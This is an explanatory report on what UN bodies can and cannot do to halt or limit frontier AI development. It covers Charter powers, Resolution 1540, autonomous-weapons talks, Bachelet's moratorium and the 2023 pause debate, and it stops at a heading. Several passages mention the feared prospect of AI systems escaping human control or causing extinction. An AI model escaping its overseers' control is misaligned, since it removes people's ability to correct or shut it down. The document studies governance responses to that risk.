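# The United Nations on halting or limiting frontier AI

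## What UN bodies can do about AI development

The United Nations (UN) is an organisation of 193 states whose founding treaty, the Charter of 1945, commits it to keeping the peace and to economic and social cooperation. Since 2023 its Secretary-General, António Guterres, has called advanced artificial intelligence (AI) a possible threat to human existence and has publicly supported an international agency for it. UN bodies have since produced an expert report, held several Security Council meetings on AI, and set up a scientific panel and a yearly dialogue between governments. By December 2026 the heads of leading AI companies were also asking for a slower pace.

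Many UN texts on AI deal with how people use it, such as in weapons that pick human targets or in faked videos. A limit on use forbids applying AI to a given purpose. A limit on development governs whether, how fast or how far developers may build more capable systems, regardless of their use. The difference matters most for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time and those that developers are training to surpass them. One danger that people fear from such systems is loss of control, where nobody can any longer direct, correct or shut down an AI system. A ban on particular uses would not obviously prevent that.

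The Security Council is the only UN organ that can require a state to halt or limit frontier AI development without that state's consent, and any of the Council's five permanent members can veto such a decision.

### The Secretary-General

Article 97 of the United Nations Charter makes the Secretary-General the organisation's chief administrative officer. Article 99 also gives him the political power to bring to the Security Council any matter he thinks may threaten international peace. He can also convene people, as Guterres did in 2023 when he brought experts together in the High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence. Neither he nor his staff may take instructions from a government, so he is free to voice concerns that the member states would never agree on.

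No article of the UN Charter allows the Secretary-General to regulate a technology or give a state an order. In June 2023, Guterres told reporters that he would favour an AI agency inspired by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which promotes civilian nuclear energy and checks that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. He acknowledged that "only member states can create it, not the Secretariat of the United Nations", according to Inquirer Business' *UN chief backs idea of global AI watchdog like nuclear agency*.

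The next secretary-general will also be free to drop Guterres's positions on AI. Guterres leaves office on 31 December 2026 after ten years, and by early December the Security Council had held ten straw polls without agreeing on a successor. The Associated Press report on the polls, published by ABC News as *UN still hasn't agreed on its next secretary-general* (2026), lists AI among the issues that divide the council's five veto-holding members.

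### The General Assembly

Every member state has one vote in the General Assembly. The Charter gives the Assembly limited powers to discuss, consider, initiate studies and recommend. Recommendations on peace and security need a two-thirds majority, and the Assembly must refer any such question that calls for action to the Security Council. It has more authority over the UN's own affairs, where it sets the budget, which members must pay for, and can set up whatever subsidiary bodies it thinks necessary under Article 22.

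The UN General Assembly used its authority in August 2025 to establish the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Such bodies can gather evidence and bring governments together, but they cannot forbid a company to train a model because the Assembly has no such power to delegate.

Even a recommendation can divide UN members. In late November 2026, a General Assembly committee approved a Russian draft on AI governance by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). The Russian newspaper Kommersant gives 42 abstentions in *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026). The draft excludes military AI and would affirm the UN's role in bringing countries together to discuss other uses of AI in economic development. The United States objected that the draft favoured particular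 technologies, the United Kingdom that it lacked consensus, and Canada mainly to the procedure. The vote is therefore weak evidence of how states would receive a limit on frontier AI. The full Assembly was to consider the draft in December, but adopting it would not require any state to act.

### The Security Council

The Security Council has fifteen members. Ten serve two-year terms, and five are permanent: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Under Article 25 of the Charter, all UN members have agreed to carry out the Council's decisions. Decisions on anything but procedure need nine votes, including the "concurring votes" of the five permanent members (Article 27). In practice, an abstention by a permanent member does not block a draft, but a vote against, known as a veto, does. *Journey of a Security Council resolution* (UN News, 2024) reports that since the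 Gaza war began in October 2023, some drafts have fallen short of nine votes and others have been vetoed.

The Council's strongest powers come from Chapter VII of the Charter. To use them, it first determines under Article 39 that a threat to the peace exists. It may then order measures short of force under Article 41, such as cutting economic relations or communications with a state. If it judges those inadequate, it may turn to military action under Article 42. The Charter generally keeps the UN out of matters within a state's domestic jurisdiction, except for enforcement measures under Chapter VII. Most governments would consider the regulation of their own AI companies a domestic matter. Under Article 103, a state's duties under the Charter also override its duties under any other treaty.

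Article 39 of the UN Charter does not limit a "threat to the peace" to armies or weapons. The Security Council could legally determine that some kinds of AI development threaten the peace and tell every state what to do about them. In his January 2026 remarks on *Reaffirming international rule of law*, Guterres reminded the Council's members that the "Security Council alone adopts decisions binding on all." The obstacle is political, because the companies that build the most capable systems are mostly American, their closest rivals are Chinese, and both governments hold a veto.

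### Resolution 1540, a rule for every state

Most Council decisions concern a particular conflict or country. The UN Security Council's *Resolution 1540* (2004) is different, and it is probably the nearest precedent for a Council rule on a technology. The Council adopted it unanimously on 28 April 2004, out of concern that terrorists might obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. It opens by affirming that the spread of such weapons threatens international peace, which is the finding that Chapter VII requires. Three duties for all states follow:

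- They must not support any non-State actor that tries to develop, acquire, make, possess, move or use these weapons.
- They must adopt and enforce laws that prohibit non-State actors from doing any of those things.
- They must keep domestic controls over the weapons and related materials, including physical protection, border checks and export controls.

The forbidden acts include developing the weapons as well as using them, so the Council has already imposed a narrow limit on development. It also obliged states to pass laws binding private persons, whom it does not normally govern. It created a committee of all fifteen Council members and called on states to report to the committee within six months. The committee was to last two years at most, but the Council has since extended its mandate four times, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *UN Security Council Resolution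 1540* (2024).

Chatham House's legal briefing *Terrorism and Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2004) pointed out that the resolution had the advantage of coming into being faster than treaties usually do. It also warned that the text did not authorise force and that its effect would depend largely on whether the committee and supporting states could get it implemented. The Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group, considers the first three paragraphs, which use the phrase "all states shall", to be legally binding and the rest to carry political weight.

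A version of Resolution 1540 for frontier AI would face difficulties that the 2004 text did not. The resolution filled gaps around existing treaties on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and left the rights and duties under those treaties untouched, but frontier AI has no such treaty. The five permanent members also gave up very little in 2004, because the resolution restricts non-State actors and leaves the five powers' own arsenals alone. They negotiated the American draft among themselves for months before the ten elected members saw it, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Security Council Resolution 1540*. The resolution defines a "non-State actor" as a person or entity not acting under the lawful authority of any state. A company that trains a model under a government licence would arguably fall outside that definition, so a close copy of the text would let each government exempt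 its own laboratories.

### Agencies rest on treaties

Creating an agency with inspectors instead requires a treaty. The *Statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1957), published in the United Nations Treaty Series, begins "The Parties hereto establish an International Atomic Energy Agency", and the parties are states. A conference at UN headquarters approved the text on 23 October 1956, according to the IAEA's *Statute*, and it came into force on 29 July 1957, once enough governments had ratified it.

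UN organs can help such a process along. Article 59 of the Charter directs the organisation to start negotiations, where appropriate, for new specialised agencies in economic, social and related fields. States must still negotiate the terms, sign and ratify. A treaty can contain much more detail than a Council resolution, including rules for verification, in which an outside party checks that a state or company keeps to a limit. But a treaty binds only the states that join, so an AI treaty without the United States or China would leave out most of the developers it was meant for.

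### How much a UN text weighs

The same words about AI have different consequences in a speech, an expert report, a statement or a resolution. A speech by the Secretary-General commits nobody, though it may set an agenda. An expert report commits nobody either. Its authority comes from its evidence and the standing of its signatories, and it can be blunter than a text negotiated by governments.

A presidential statement is a text that all members of the Security Council agree on and its president reads out at a public meeting, according to the United Nations' table *Major types of actions taken by the Security Council*. Any single member can therefore block a presidential statement, whereas a resolution can pass against the wishes of six elected members. Presidential statements became common only in the early 1990s, and resolutions remain the only form that the Council's rules of procedure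 recognise, according to Security Council Report's *In Hindsight* (2012).

Whether a presidential statement by the Security Council can bind states is disputed. The usual answer is no, and CFR Education's teaching guide, *Boko Haram in Nigeria in 2017 (UNSC)*, gives it without qualification. Sievers and Daws (2016), in *Presidential statements adopted in 2015 which contain mandatory language*, argue that a statement's content determines whether it binds, because the Charter refers to the Council's "decisions" without prescribing a format for them. They list seven presidential statements from 2015 in which the Council "demands" something, for instance that the armed group Boko Haram release its captives. They also concede that members put most mandatory terms into resolutions, because people generally take resolutions more seriously.

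A UN resolution is not necessarily binding. The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law's *Soft law* counts most UN resolutions as non-binding, including those the Security Council adopts outside Chapter VII, and says the reason is often the vague wording that states choose to reach consensus. In March 2024 the Council demanded a ceasefire in Gaza by fourteen votes, with the United States abstaining, and *Binding or Not?* (2024), a law journal article, examines whether that resolution was binding. A resolution's verbs are a fair guide to its status. "Decides" and "demands" suggest an obligation, while "calls upon" and "encourages" suggest there is none.

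On AI, Council members have sometimes settled for something weaker than any of these forms. On 31 December 2025, Slovenia, France, Denmark and Greece issued a joint statement on AI and international security in their own names. Allison Pytlak of the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, noted that the statement takes no position on AI governance. She attributed its careful language to disagreement over whether the Council should have any role in governing AI.

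### A scale of endorsement

Calls to restrain AI development take several forms. A moratorium stops work now and allows it to resume after a set time or once a stated condition is met. A conditional halt allows work to continue, but commits developers to slow or stop if a stated danger sign appears or a safeguard is missing. A compute cap limits how much computation a developer may use to train one AI system.

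Five steps, in order of how close a text comes to restraining development itself, make it possible to compare speeches and resolutions over the years:

1. Warning of risk.
2. Limits on use.
3. Safeguards or oversight for frontier AI, such as testing, reporting or common standards, while development goes on.
4. A conditional halt.
5. A moratorium or compute cap now.

The steps are not ordered by strictness or legal force. A total ban on one kind of weapon, at step two, may constrain governments far more than a loose testing standard at step three. A Chapter VII resolution at step two would change every state's legal obligations, which a speech at step five does not do.

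Three invented examples of diplomatic language illustrate the scale. "We are gravely concerned that advanced AI may one day escape human control" is a warning, which is step one however strongly it is worded. "States shall not deploy AI systems that select human targets without human control" is a firm rule, but it belongs at step two because developers could obey it and still build systems of any capability. "States will suspend all training runs above an agreed size until inspectors can examine them" is a moratorium, which is step five.

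The sentence "The development of frontier AI must not outpace the safeguards needed to keep it under human control" is harder to place. A government that wants more money for safety research could sign it, taking it to mean that safeguards should catch up (step three), and so could one that wants development to wait for safeguards (step four). The sentence does not specify what would have to stop, what would trigger the stop or who would decide that the trigger had been met. A text that lacks either of the first two counts as step three, because a developer could carry on as before and claim to be complying.

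Speeches often include requests at more than one step. On 24 November 2026, Guterres asked the Security Council for common baselines for frontier AI, shared methods to evaluate and verify its risks, and independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). Those requests belong at step three, while his renewed call in the same speech for a binding treaty on lethal autonomous weapons belongs at step two.

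## Bans and moratoria the UN sought on particular uses of AI, 2018 to 2026

Since at least 2018, UN officials have been asking governments to ban or suspend AI weapons that kill without human control, AI products that seriously threaten human rights, and the use of AI for scoring and mass surveillance of citizens.

The longest-running effort concerns autonomous weapons, which, once activated, can find, select and attack targets without further human involvement. Diplomats call them lethal autonomous weapons systems, and campaigners call them "killer robots".

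### Guterres's call for a ban

In November 2018, Guterres told the Web Summit, a technology conference in Lisbon, that machines with the power and discretion to take human lives were politically unacceptable and morally repugnant, and "should be banned by international law". He used nearly the same words again in May 2025, according to UN News' *‘Politically unacceptable, morally repugnant’* (2025).

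He added a deadline in July 2023, when his policy brief *A New Agenda for Peace* recommended that member states conclude a legally binding treaty by 2026. The treaty would prohibit autonomous weapons that work without human control or oversight and that cannot be used in line with international humanitarian law, which protects civilians and limits suffering in war. It would regulate all other autonomous weapons. That October, he and Mirjana Spoljaric, president of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), jointly asked states to negotiate such a treaty by 2026, according to UNOG Newsroom's *Autonomous weapon controls*.

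Guterres wanted restrictions as well as bans. When he and Spoljaric renewed their appeal in August 2026, they asked for both but not for a blanket ban, according to the Associated Press' *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules* (2026). A ship's defence system that fires automatically at incoming missiles, for example, would probably remain legal, subject to conditions.

Human Rights Watch (2025) describes the 2026 deadline as a date for concluding a treaty, which matches the 2023 policy brief, but ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) describes it as a date for launching negotiations. By December 2026, states had neither concluded a treaty nor launched negotiations.

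### Twelve years of talks in Geneva

States have mostly discussed these weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which dates from 1981 and has 128 parties. The parties add a protocol for each type of weapon. In 1995 they agreed to ban blinding laser weapons before anyone had used them, so there is a precedent for acting early. But the parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision.

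The talks began in 2014 and moved slowly. In November 2018, shortly after Guterres spoke in Lisbon, governments extended them with "no clear objective", according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Handful of Countries* (2018). At the convention's review conference in 2021, governments could agree only on ten more days of expert meetings. The Arms Control Association's *Conference Makes No Progress on Robotic Weapons* reports that experts thought this gave no mandate for substantive work on a binding measure.

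In November 2023 the parties gave their expert group until the end of 2026 to draw up "elements" of an instrument, without deciding whether it would be legally binding. Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, describe growing support for the approach Guterres wanted, which would prohibit some weapons and limit the rest. States still disagreed about which weapons belonged in each group.

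They also argued over the definition. China, Israel, Russia and the United States were among the few that insisted on the word "lethal". Most states wanted to delete it, partly because it might exempt weapons that injure people or destroy objects. India, Japan and Singapore wanted to cover only weapons that identify targets as well as select and attack them, to exclude guided missiles. Bruun and colleagues attribute these seemingly technical disputes to states' interest in how much of their weaponry the talks would cover.

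The expert group finished its work in early September 2026. All 128 parties accepted the text, which AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) described as a first step towards talks on a possible treaty. According to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), the text provides that states should operate autonomous weapons under a responsible human chain of command, limit the types of target and the duration and area of an attack, and make it possible to stop the weapon where feasible. It also provides that states cannot transfer responsibility to a machine.

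The ICRC objected that the experts had mostly restated general principles of existing law. The text lacked two prohibitions the ICRC wanted, one on autonomous weapons that target people and one on those whose behaviour nobody can predict.

### The General Assembly votes

A single state cannot block a General Assembly resolution, so supporters of a treaty also sought one there. Austria led a resolution in December 2023 that asked the Secretary-General to collect states' views. The Secretary-General repeated his call for a treaty by 2026 in the resulting report, as Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2024) noted. A second resolution, in December 2024, led to two days of consultations in New York the following May, which 96 states attended. The Assembly adopted a third in December 2025.

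The margins were large throughout. In the First Committee, the Assembly's disarmament committee, 164 states voted for the 2023 draft and 5 against, with 8 abstentions. On 29 October 2026 the committee voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, for a stronger draft that called on the convention's parties to move to negotiations. 日本時事新聞 lists the opponents as the United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus, with China abstaining. The United States supported the 2023 and 2024 resolutions but began voting against such resolutions in 2025.

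These votes are good evidence that most governments would accept a binding limit on this use of AI, but much weaker evidence that such a limit would work, since the opponents include two of the leading military powers.

### What became of the 2026 deadline

Guterres and Spoljaric had called the convention's review conference in Geneva, from 16 to 21 November 2026, the "clearest path available" to negotiations. Deen (2026) reports in *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* that Guterres, in a video message to the conference, urged delegates to move towards a binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions".

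Seven states (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) proposed negotiating a protocol within a year. They argued that negotiators could settle the remaining disputes and that another round of discussion would only repeat them. The United States preferred a non-binding text, which states could revise as technology changed and apply without waiting for ratification. It also argued that autonomous functions could reduce the danger to civilians if militaries used them properly, and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits.

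| | What states would produce | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States' proposal | Non-binding text | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 a year |
| Seven states' proposal | New protocol | Draft for the parties' 2027 meeting | 25 in 2027 |
| Decision | Text of undecided legal status | Report to the parties' 2028 meeting | 10 a year |

Delegates reached the compromise at 4:30 on the Saturday morning, according to NPR's *Killer robots* (2026). Tariq Rauf, a former head of verification and security policy at the IAEA, told Deen that delegates had agreed to "elaborate" an instrument and had avoided the word "negotiate". At Russia's insistence, they also dropped "prohibitions and restrictions", the phrase in Guterres's message.

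The decision is still a small advance. The expert group previously had to list elements of an instrument, and must now draft the instrument itself. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement", but acknowledged that people could see the glass as half empty. The group next meets in March 2027, and is to recommend in its 2028 report whether the parties should adopt the text as a binding protocol. The parties would then have to agree by consensus, and governments would have to ratify the protocol.

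In December 2026 there was no treaty and no agreed date to start negotiations. On 24 November Guterres again called for urgent negotiations (Deeb, 2026, *U.N. urges responsible AI use and safeguards against autonomous weapons*). Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, also asked for a treaty that month.

Supporters could negotiate a treaty outside the convention, as states did for anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Rauf thinks this depends on what the experts achieve by 2028 and on whether the pro-treaty majority has the will to change venue. Such a treaty could be stricter because its opponents would have no say in it, but it would not bind them.

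Governments have made even less progress on military AI in general. At talks in Geneva in 2026, they considered options ranging from a binding ban on AI in targeting systems to a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill people. They reached no consensus, according to the Arms Control Association (2026).

### Bachelet's moratorium

The UN's clearest early request for a moratorium came on 15 September 2021. Michelle Bachelet, then High Commissioner for Human Rights, called for a halt, until adequate safeguards were in place, to the sale and use of AI systems that pose a serious risk to human rights. Like the Secretary-General, she could only recommend such a halt.

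Bachelet made the call as she published *The right to privacy in the digital age* (2021), a report to the Human Rights Council. It dealt with AI in areas such as policing, border control, public services and hiring, and it contained three separate requests of this kind:

- States should ban AI applications that nobody can operate in compliance with international human rights law.
- They should suspend the sale and use of systems that carry a high risk for human rights, "unless and until adequate safeguards to protect human rights are in place".
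- They should suspend remote biometric recognition in public spaces, such as cameras that identify passers-by by their faces.

Bachelet argued for a moratorium so that a technology's risks would be assessed before it was used. Assessing and addressing those risks takes time, and in the meantime companies sell the technology and public authorities use it on people.

The report set more precise conditions for lifting the moratorium on biometric recognition than for lifting the one on the broader group of high-risk systems. For biometric recognition, authorities would at least have to show that they complied with privacy and data protection standards and that the technology had no significant accuracy or discrimination problems. For the high-risk systems, the report did not specify which safeguards would be adequate or who would judge them, so a government could have declared the condition met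 immediately.

No UN body made the request binding. In March 2024 the General Assembly adopted, without a vote, a resolution on AI that called on states to refrain from or cease using AI systems that are "impossible to operate in compliance with international human rights law". That is close to the ban Bachelet wanted, but the Assembly did not ask for a suspension of sales.

The European Union went further with its AI Act of 2024, which prohibits several practices, including certain forms of social scoring, and restricts police use of live facial recognition in public. Bachelet's influence on the law is hard to establish, since the European Commission had proposed it five months before her call.

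### UNESCO on social scoring and mass surveillance

Two months after Bachelet's call, the members of UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, adopted the *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2021). It states that "AI systems should not be used for social scoring or mass surveillance purposes." Social scoring usually means rating people on their behaviour or personal traits and treating them better or worse as a result. The sentence ends a passage on proportionality, under which anyone choosing an AI method should be able to show that it suits a legitimate aim and respects human rights.

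UNESCO had 193 member states at the time, including China but not the United States, which had left at the end of 2018 and rejoined in 2023. Despite its broad support, the recommendation does not bind states as a treaty does, although members are expected to report on how they apply it. The text also leaves "social scoring" and "mass surveillance" undefined, so a government with a large camera network could endorse the sentence and deny that it applied.

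### Whether a ban on sales limits development

All these requests belong at step two of the scale of endorsement, limits on use. A company could obey UNESCO's prohibition by refusing to build a scoring system for a government and still train more capable models for other customers. Similarly, the proposed weapons treaty would apply to a drone guided by vehicle-recognition software, but not to a delivery robot using the same software.

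Some weapons treaties, such as the 1997 convention on anti-personnel mines, prohibit development and production as well as use, and states could write an autonomous weapons treaty the same way. Such a treaty would still not limit how capable a general-purpose system may become. After the November conference, the ICRC cited signs that AI may act beyond the control of its developers and users. Many calls to slow frontier AI rest on the same fear, but the ICRC concluded only that a weapons treaty was needed sooner.

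Bachelet's moratorium is a harder case because it covers sales. A company that cannot sell a product loses income it would use to develop the next one, and investors may stop funding the research. Her wording also covers "AI systems" that carry a high risk, whatever the customer intends to do with them. One could argue that today's frontier models fit this description, because they can help police monitor citizens or criminals defraud them. On that reading, no company could sell such a model until adequate safeguards were in place, and a long suspension could slow the whole industry.

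The context of 2021 counts against the broad reading. Bachelet was writing about privacy, more than a year before ChatGPT's release, and her examples were products for particular tasks. Even on that reading, a company with enough money could keep training larger models, because training a model is not selling it or, in the ordinary sense, using it. Her moratorium would therefore do little about a system that escaped its developers' control before it reached the market.

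Lawmakers can deliberately separate the two kinds of rule. The EU's AI Act forbids companies from selling or using AI systems for certain practices, but it generally exempts research, testing and development before a system goes on the market, except for testing in real-world conditions.

Bachelet's call remains a limit on use, though it might indirectly affect development. Later proposals for frontier AI share its requirement that safeguards be in place before the activity may resume. To turn the call into a limit on development, a government would have to apply the same condition to training.

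## 2023: Guterres warns of existential risk and the Security Council first discusses AI

The best-known request to suspend AI training came from outside the UN. On 22 March, the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter signed by researchers and technology executives. It called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. If the laboratories could not agree on this quickly, the letter called for governments to impose a moratorium, which puts it at step five of the scale of endorsement.

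On 30 May the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war (Center for AI Safety, *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, 2023). The statement had more than 350 signatories (Roose, *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*, 2023) and contained no request to slow or stop AI development.

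### How UN offices reacted to the pause letter

UNESCO responded to the letter on 30 March 2023, noting that over 1,000 technology workers had asked for a pause and calling on governments to implement its 2021 *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* immediately. In the release, reprinted in Coordinates magazine's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), UNESCO said the recommendation "provides all the necessary safeguards". According to Fox News, the agency also called stronger ethical rules "the challenge of our time". The two remarks are consistent only if the rules already existed on paper and governments had failed to apply them.

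The signatories wanted laboratories to stop because the laboratories were building systems that nobody, including their creators, could understand, predict or reliably control. UNESCO's prohibitions on social scoring and mass surveillance would not have stopped that work.

Guterres's spokesman, Stéphane Dujarric, also spoke about AI on 30 March, after a fake photograph of Pope Francis in a white puffer jacket had spread online. He called the technology "very worrying" and wanted companies to release it responsibly. A journalist asked whether Guterres was considering new UN structures for AI. Dujarric replied that the UN would keep bringing governments, companies and civil society together to find "accepted guidelines", partly to ensure that AI "doesn't lead us on a path that we can't come back from". Nobody mentions the pause letter in the transcript, the United Nations' *Daily Press Briefing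 by the Office of the Spokesperson for the Secretary-General*.

By 22 May the spokesman was using stronger language, telling reporters that Guterres had expressed "extreme worry" about the lack of regulation and safeguards, "especially when it comes to autonomous weapons", and that the issue kept him up at night. Dujarric's deputy, Farhan Haq, asked for careful monitoring and for standards to ensure that AI "is not open to abuse". *Is There a UN Role in Artificial Intelligence Chatbot?* (Deen, 2023) reported that Haq did not rule out a UN conference on the subject. Weapons and abuse both concern how AI is used, and neither spokesman suggested that developers should slow down.

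### The policy brief on a Global Digital Compact

Dujarric also mentioned a forthcoming policy paper, the United Nations' *Policy brief 5* (2023). In it, Guterres proposed a Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital technology for member states to negotiate before a summit in 2024. Only a few of the brief's paragraphs deal with AI. Guterres remarked that it was harder to bring a soft toy to market than an AI chatbot. He complained that companies were racing to sell AI before its outputs were "explainable and reliable" and before anyone had fully assessed the consequences.

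He made several recommendations to member states:

- Launch a global research effort with industry to make AI safe, interpretable and aligned with human values.
- Consider requiring companies to spend a minimum share of their AI investment on governance and alignment.
- Consider a fund for research on "the existential risks that could arise from ungoverned AI evolution", an idea he took from another expert group.
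- Establish a high-level advisory body for AI.
- Consider prohibiting applications whose effects nobody can justify under international human rights law.

The only prohibition on the list, step two, covers applications. The spending requirement might have slowed development a little by diverting companies' money from larger models to alignment research, but Guterres did not suggest a figure.

Elsewhere in the brief, Guterres came closer to asking developers to wait. He wanted governments, companies and others to ensure that new technologies fit human rights and values before "their widespread application", for instance in the economy or the armed forces. Like the moratorium Bachelet called for in 2021, this condition applies to using a system but not to training it.

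### The press conference of 12 June

Guterres called the press conference to present a brief on a different subject, online disinformation and hate speech. He opened with generative AI, which produces text and images, and said the loudest warnings came from its own developers. He said these scientists and experts had declared AI an "existential threat to humanity" and put it "on a par with the risk of nuclear war". The transcript is Guterres's *Secretary-General Urges Broad Engagement from All Stakeholders*.

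Guterres was therefore relaying a comparison with nuclear war made by people in the field, evidently in the statement of 30 May, and he added that "we must take those warnings seriously." *UN chief warns AI threat on par with 'nuclear war'* (Massoud, 2023) attributed the comparison to Guterres himself in its opening line, although it quoted his sentence further down. The paraphrase was also slightly stronger than the statement. The signatories had ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside nuclear war as a priority, which does not necessarily mean that they thought it equally great, though the organisers' own headline came close to that claim.

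He then said that generative AI "must not distract us from the damage digital technology is already doing". Most of his proposals that day concerned social media platforms.

#### An agency like the IAEA

Edith Lederer of the Associated Press asked whether the UN should bring world leaders together on AI immediately, given the warning from 350 scientists. Guterres replied that he did not want to compete with a member state that had already announced a summit for that year. He planned to appoint a scientific advisory board within days and to create a high-level advisory body on AI after the UN's September summit on development. He also said he "would be favourable to the idea" of an AI agency "inspired by" the IAEA.

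When a journalist asked him to expand, Guterres first cautioned that only member states could create such an agency. He said he would see it positively because the IAEA is "a very solid, knowledge-based institution" and, "even if limited, it has some regulatory functions".

Guterres did not say what the new agency would regulate or whether its staff could inspect laboratories. An agency with inspectors might one day check that companies were complying with a limit on development, but he proposed no such limit. His suggestion belongs at step three, oversight while development continues.

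In answer to another question, he argued that AI moves so quickly that norms written today "will probably be outdated tomorrow", which helps explain why he was vague about rules. He mostly preferred codes of conduct that governments, companies and scientists would keep revising. He made an exception for "some red lines", which governments would have to define among themselves. He gave the example of weapons that kill without human agency.

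#### His own warning, and the question about a pause

James Bays of Al Jazeera asked Guterres what he himself thought of AI. Guterres began with what it could do for health, education and the environment. He said the serious problem was "the possible removal of human agency", and he wanted to make sure that the future evolution of AI did not create "a monster that nobody will be able to control". This was still only a warning (step one), but this time he was not quoting anyone, and he was talking about loss of control over AI itself, whereas his spokesmen had talked mainly about its misuse.

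The last question came from Joseph Klein of Canada Free Press, who asked whether Guterres supported the pause in AI development that technology executives had called for. "I think a pause can be an interesting idea", Guterres replied, but he did not think it would "solve the problem". He said everyone knew of situations in which there was a pause "and then everything goes on the same". He then called a pause "a positive possible idea", and said work on the other mechanisms had to move forward as quickly as possible in any case.

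Guterres neither endorsed nor rejected a pause. He objected that it might end with nothing changed, but did not argue that it would be impossible to verify or would deprive poorer countries of benefits. His objection is reasonable against a pause that simply runs for six months, but less persuasive against the one in the letter. The signatories wanted laboratories and independent experts to use the time to write shared safety protocols, which outsiders would audit, but they did not expressly make finished protocols a condition for resuming. A moratorium like Bachelet's, which would end only once adequate safeguards were in place, would have answered his objection better, but nobody at the press conference asked him about that.

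Three days later, Guterres asked for agreement on "essential guardrails to govern the development and deployment of AI", Common Dreams reported. He now explicitly included development, but he was asking for safeguards and did not ask developers to wait for them.

### The Security Council takes up AI

The United Kingdom held the Security Council's rotating monthly presidency in July 2023. Its *Letter dated 14 July 2023 from the Permanent Representative* (UN Security Council, 2023) announced a briefing on AI's "opportunities and risks for international peace and security". Early that month, Security Council Report's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) listed Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and the investor Kai-Fu Lee as the expected outside briefers. By 17 July, Security Council Report instead expected Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, and Zeng Yi, a professor at the Chinese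 Academy of Sciences.

The British foreign secretary, James Cleverly, chaired the Council's first formal meeting on AI on 18 July, although China had hosted an informal one on emerging technologies in 2021. All fifteen members spoke, and the meeting lasted a little over two hours. The verbatim record is the UN Security Council's *9381st meeting* (2023).

### Guterres asks for a new UN entity

Guterres again attributed the most serious warning to AI's creators, who had spoken of "potentially catastrophic and existential risks". But he went further himself than he had in June, arguing that the Charter's emphasis on succeeding generations gives the UN a clear mandate to bring people together to reduce long-term global risks, and that "AI poses just such a risk."

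Guterres welcomed calls from some member states for a new UN entity and named three models for it: the International Atomic Energy Agency; the International Civil Aviation Organization, which sets common standards for air travel; and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate science for governments. The entity would help countries benefit from AI, reduce its risks, and "establish and administer internationally agreed mechanisms of monitoring and governance".

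Guterres did not choose between an entity like the climate panel, which would inform governments but have no authority over them, and one like the IAEA, which could check up on them. A government could therefore support the proposal without committing itself to much. He acknowledged that AI would be hard to govern, because powerful models were already widely available, private companies led the field, and AI tools, unlike nuclear material, could cross borders "while leaving very little trace".

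Guterres also summarised what he would recommend on AI in *A New Agenda for Peace*, the policy brief he issued later that month:

- Each state should develop a national strategy on the responsible design, development and use of AI, in line with humanitarian and human rights law.
- States should negotiate norms, rules and principles for military AI.
- They should agree on a global framework for overseeing data-driven technology, including AI, in counter-terrorism.
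- They should conclude a treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026.

The first of these recommendations mentions development but leaves each government to write its own strategy. The others concern particular uses of AI. Guterres separately urged states to agree that human control of nuclear weapons "should never be withdrawn", which is also a limit on use.

Guterres closed by telling the Council that the world needed "a race to develop AI for good", with reliable and safe systems that could end poverty and cure cancer. The pause letter had asked laboratories to step back from a race, and someone who shared that view would probably have avoided the word "race".

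### The two briefers

Clark mainly argued that governments could not leave AI development "solely to private-sector actors". He compared his industry's work to building engines "without understanding the science of combustion". Since anyone with enough money and data could now create an artificial expert in a given field, he asked what kinds of experts "we" could allow people to create. He did not answer this question about limits on development.

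Clark recommended testing. He said there were no standards or even best practices for testing frontier systems for misuse and safety, so governments depended on companies for information and found it hard to hold them to account. He also said that any approach that began with "grand policy ideas" and lacked good measurements would fail. The lack of tests is a serious problem for a conditional halt, because developers cannot agree to stop at a danger sign that nobody knows how to detect. It is less of an objection to the pause proposed in the letter, which would have applied to every system more powerful than GPT-4, whether or not tests had found it dangerous. Clark's company was training such systems and would have had to stop.

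Zeng told the Council that both near-term and long-term AI carried "a risk of causing human extinction". He said people had not yet given a superintelligence any practical reason to protect humankind, and that finding a solution "may take decades". He also described existing AI systems as information-processing tools with no real understanding, and said nobody should trust them to make decisions for people.

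Zeng had signed the pause letter in March, but he did not repeat its request at the Council or say what developers should do during the decades a solution might take. He suggested that the Council set up a working group on the near-term and long-term challenges of AI. He also wanted humans to keep adequate control of all AI-enabled weapons and to make the final decision on any use of nuclear weapons.

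### The permanent members

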